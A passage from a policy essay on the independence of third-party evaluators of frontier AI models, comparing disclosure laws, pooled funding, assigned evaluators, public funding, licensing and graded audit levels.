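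The definition of independence under these rules is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the question. The AI Office can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and those experts must be independent of AI providers.

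California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The law does not require them to hire an evaluator, and it contains no test of an evaluator's independence. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, largely follows SB 53 and also leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer.

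A developer could therefore hire an evaluator it owns shares in and still comply with both states' laws. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring a yearly third-party audit, but requiring an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, in which AI companies pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, has the same weakness. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they begin, and other professionals to review the quality of the assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business from such requirements,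 but the criticism of the accord is correct.

### Designs that change who pays or who chooses

Disclosure leaves the evaluator's incentives as they were. Other proposals would alter the incentives themselves, and each has a cost.

| Design | Tie it removes or weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | One lab's power to stop paying one evaluator | If the fee is voluntary, a lab that leaves cuts every evaluator's budget |
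| Assigned evaluators | The hope that a lenient report will win the next contract | Few qualified evaluators are free of conflicts |
| Public funding | Dependence on labs' fees and on donors who own lab shares | Dependence on politicians |
| Licensing | None, but the evaluator has a licence to lose | Expense, which favours large firms |
| Graded audits | The lab's ability to limit access without readers noticing | Deep access, which is slow and risky to arrange |

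#### Pooled fees

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier labs pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent assessment so far, but its support is unpredictable and too small to meet demand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the labs that founded it and provide the first money.

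Suppose five labs each pay $4 million a year into such a fund, and an evaluator receives $2 million from it. If one lab leaves over a critical report, the fund shrinks by a fifth and the evaluator loses $400,000, whereas it could have lost the whole $2 million if that lab had been its only client. But every other evaluator also loses a fifth of its money from the fund. This would give evaluators a reason to urge one another to go easy on the labs, which they do not have when each has its own contracts.

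A compulsory fee would solve this because labs could not leave the fund. The PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms, gets most of its money this way. But if an industry body distributed the money, labs would still decide together which evaluators to support, and an evaluator that embarrassed the whole industry might receive less the following year.

#### Assigned evaluators

A fund does not stop a lab from picking a lenient evaluator. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would set standards for auditors, accredit them and assign them to labs. Labs that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that AI safety claims currently rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

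This comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, though the clearinghouse would also have to check the auditors' work, as the researchers did there.

The bigger difficulty is finding auditors to assign. Suppose the clearinghouse had to send an auditor to Anthropic and could choose only among the four organizations now working at OpenAI. A ban on auditors partly owned by the lab would exclude Goodfire. A 10% limit on money from the lab and its employees would exclude Transluce. A ban on money from foundations with large holdings in the lab might exclude METR, depending on where its grants come from. If it did, only Apollo would remain, and Apollo published research with Anthropic staff in December. The clearinghouse would have to relax a rule or wait for new auditors.

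Garcia and Singh anticipate part of this problem and want the system to provide steady funding for new auditors. That could take years to work, because an auditor needs experience with frontier models and can get it only from labs. In the meantime, the clearinghouse could allow some ties, publish its reasons for each exception, and send the same lab two auditors with different ties.

The voluntary fee is harder to defend because a lab that expects a bad audit has the most reason to stay out. Such labs would join the clearinghouse only if insurers, large customers or the government required its audits.

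#### Public funding

If governments paid for evaluations from taxes, evaluators would not have to depend on fees from labs or on donors who own shares in them. Small amounts of public money already reach the field, for example through the EU AI Office's contracts with METR and Epoch.

Evaluators would then depend on politicians. A government that wants its country's labs to succeed may resist a report that one of their models is dangerous, and a government that has quarrelled with a lab may accept such a report too readily. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two US Supreme Court decisions have made this problem worse by limiting the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* required courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and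 Singh conclude that a federal body should oversee private auditors, since agencies will find it harder to test models neutrally themselves.

That would give politicians less direct influence over the findings, though they would still control the overseer's budget and leadership, as they do at the PCAOB. Multi-year funding would help, because an evaluator could then publish an unwelcome report without facing a budget vote the next month.

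#### Licensing

Under a licensing system, an evaluator would need a regulator's approval before its audits counted for legal or commercial purposes. The evaluator's ties to labs would remain, but it would also hold a valuable license that the regulator, not a lab, could revoke.

In DeAngelo's terms, licensing raises the cost of exposure. In the earlier example, an evaluator with $3.6 million of future access at stake faced an expected cost of only $2 million for softening a report. If exposure also meant losing a licence worth $20 million, the expected cost would rise to $4 million at the same 10% chance of exposure, and the evaluator would do better by reporting honestly. Inspections that doubled the chance of exposure would have the same effect without the licence. These figures are invented, but they show why a licence without inspections would be weak. Licensing also would not help with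 biases that evaluators do not notice.

Accreditation is expensive for small organizations, and most organizations that can examine a frontier model's internals are small. Large assurance firms already know how to pass such reviews. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to sell a package that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani is also on METR's board and signed the Forum's letter, so the certification market has ties to the existing evaluators too.

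A licence could also go to the wrong people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". That might happen if a lab could answer every complaint by pointing to a licensed auditor's certificate. The certificate could also go out of date quickly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that an AI system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today.

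#### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing is the most detailed plan for how the audits themselves should work. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

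The levels address the evaluator's dependence on the lab for access, which money-based reforms leave in place. A lab can now restrict what an evaluator sees, and most readers will still take away only that an outside organization found no serious problem. With graded audits, a lab that refused the access needed for a higher level would receive a lower one, so even people who read only the grade would know that access had been limited. For example, if OpenAI showed Apollo only one part of one model's training, nobody could call the result a high-level audit.

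*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* bases its proposal on eight principles, including independence. The auditors would examine the company as well as its models. They would cover harms ranging from deliberate misuse and stolen model weights to users' emotional dependence on chatbots. No existing evaluator has expertise in all these areas, so a lab would probably need several auditors or one large firm that hired specialists.

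Higher levels require auditors to see more of a lab's secrets for longer, which raises the risk of leaks and the price of the audit. An auditor that spends years inside one company also has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement, so the highest levels would need the strongest protection against dismissal. Labs have little reason to seek a high level until someone they need, such as an insurer or a government customer, refuses to accept a low one.
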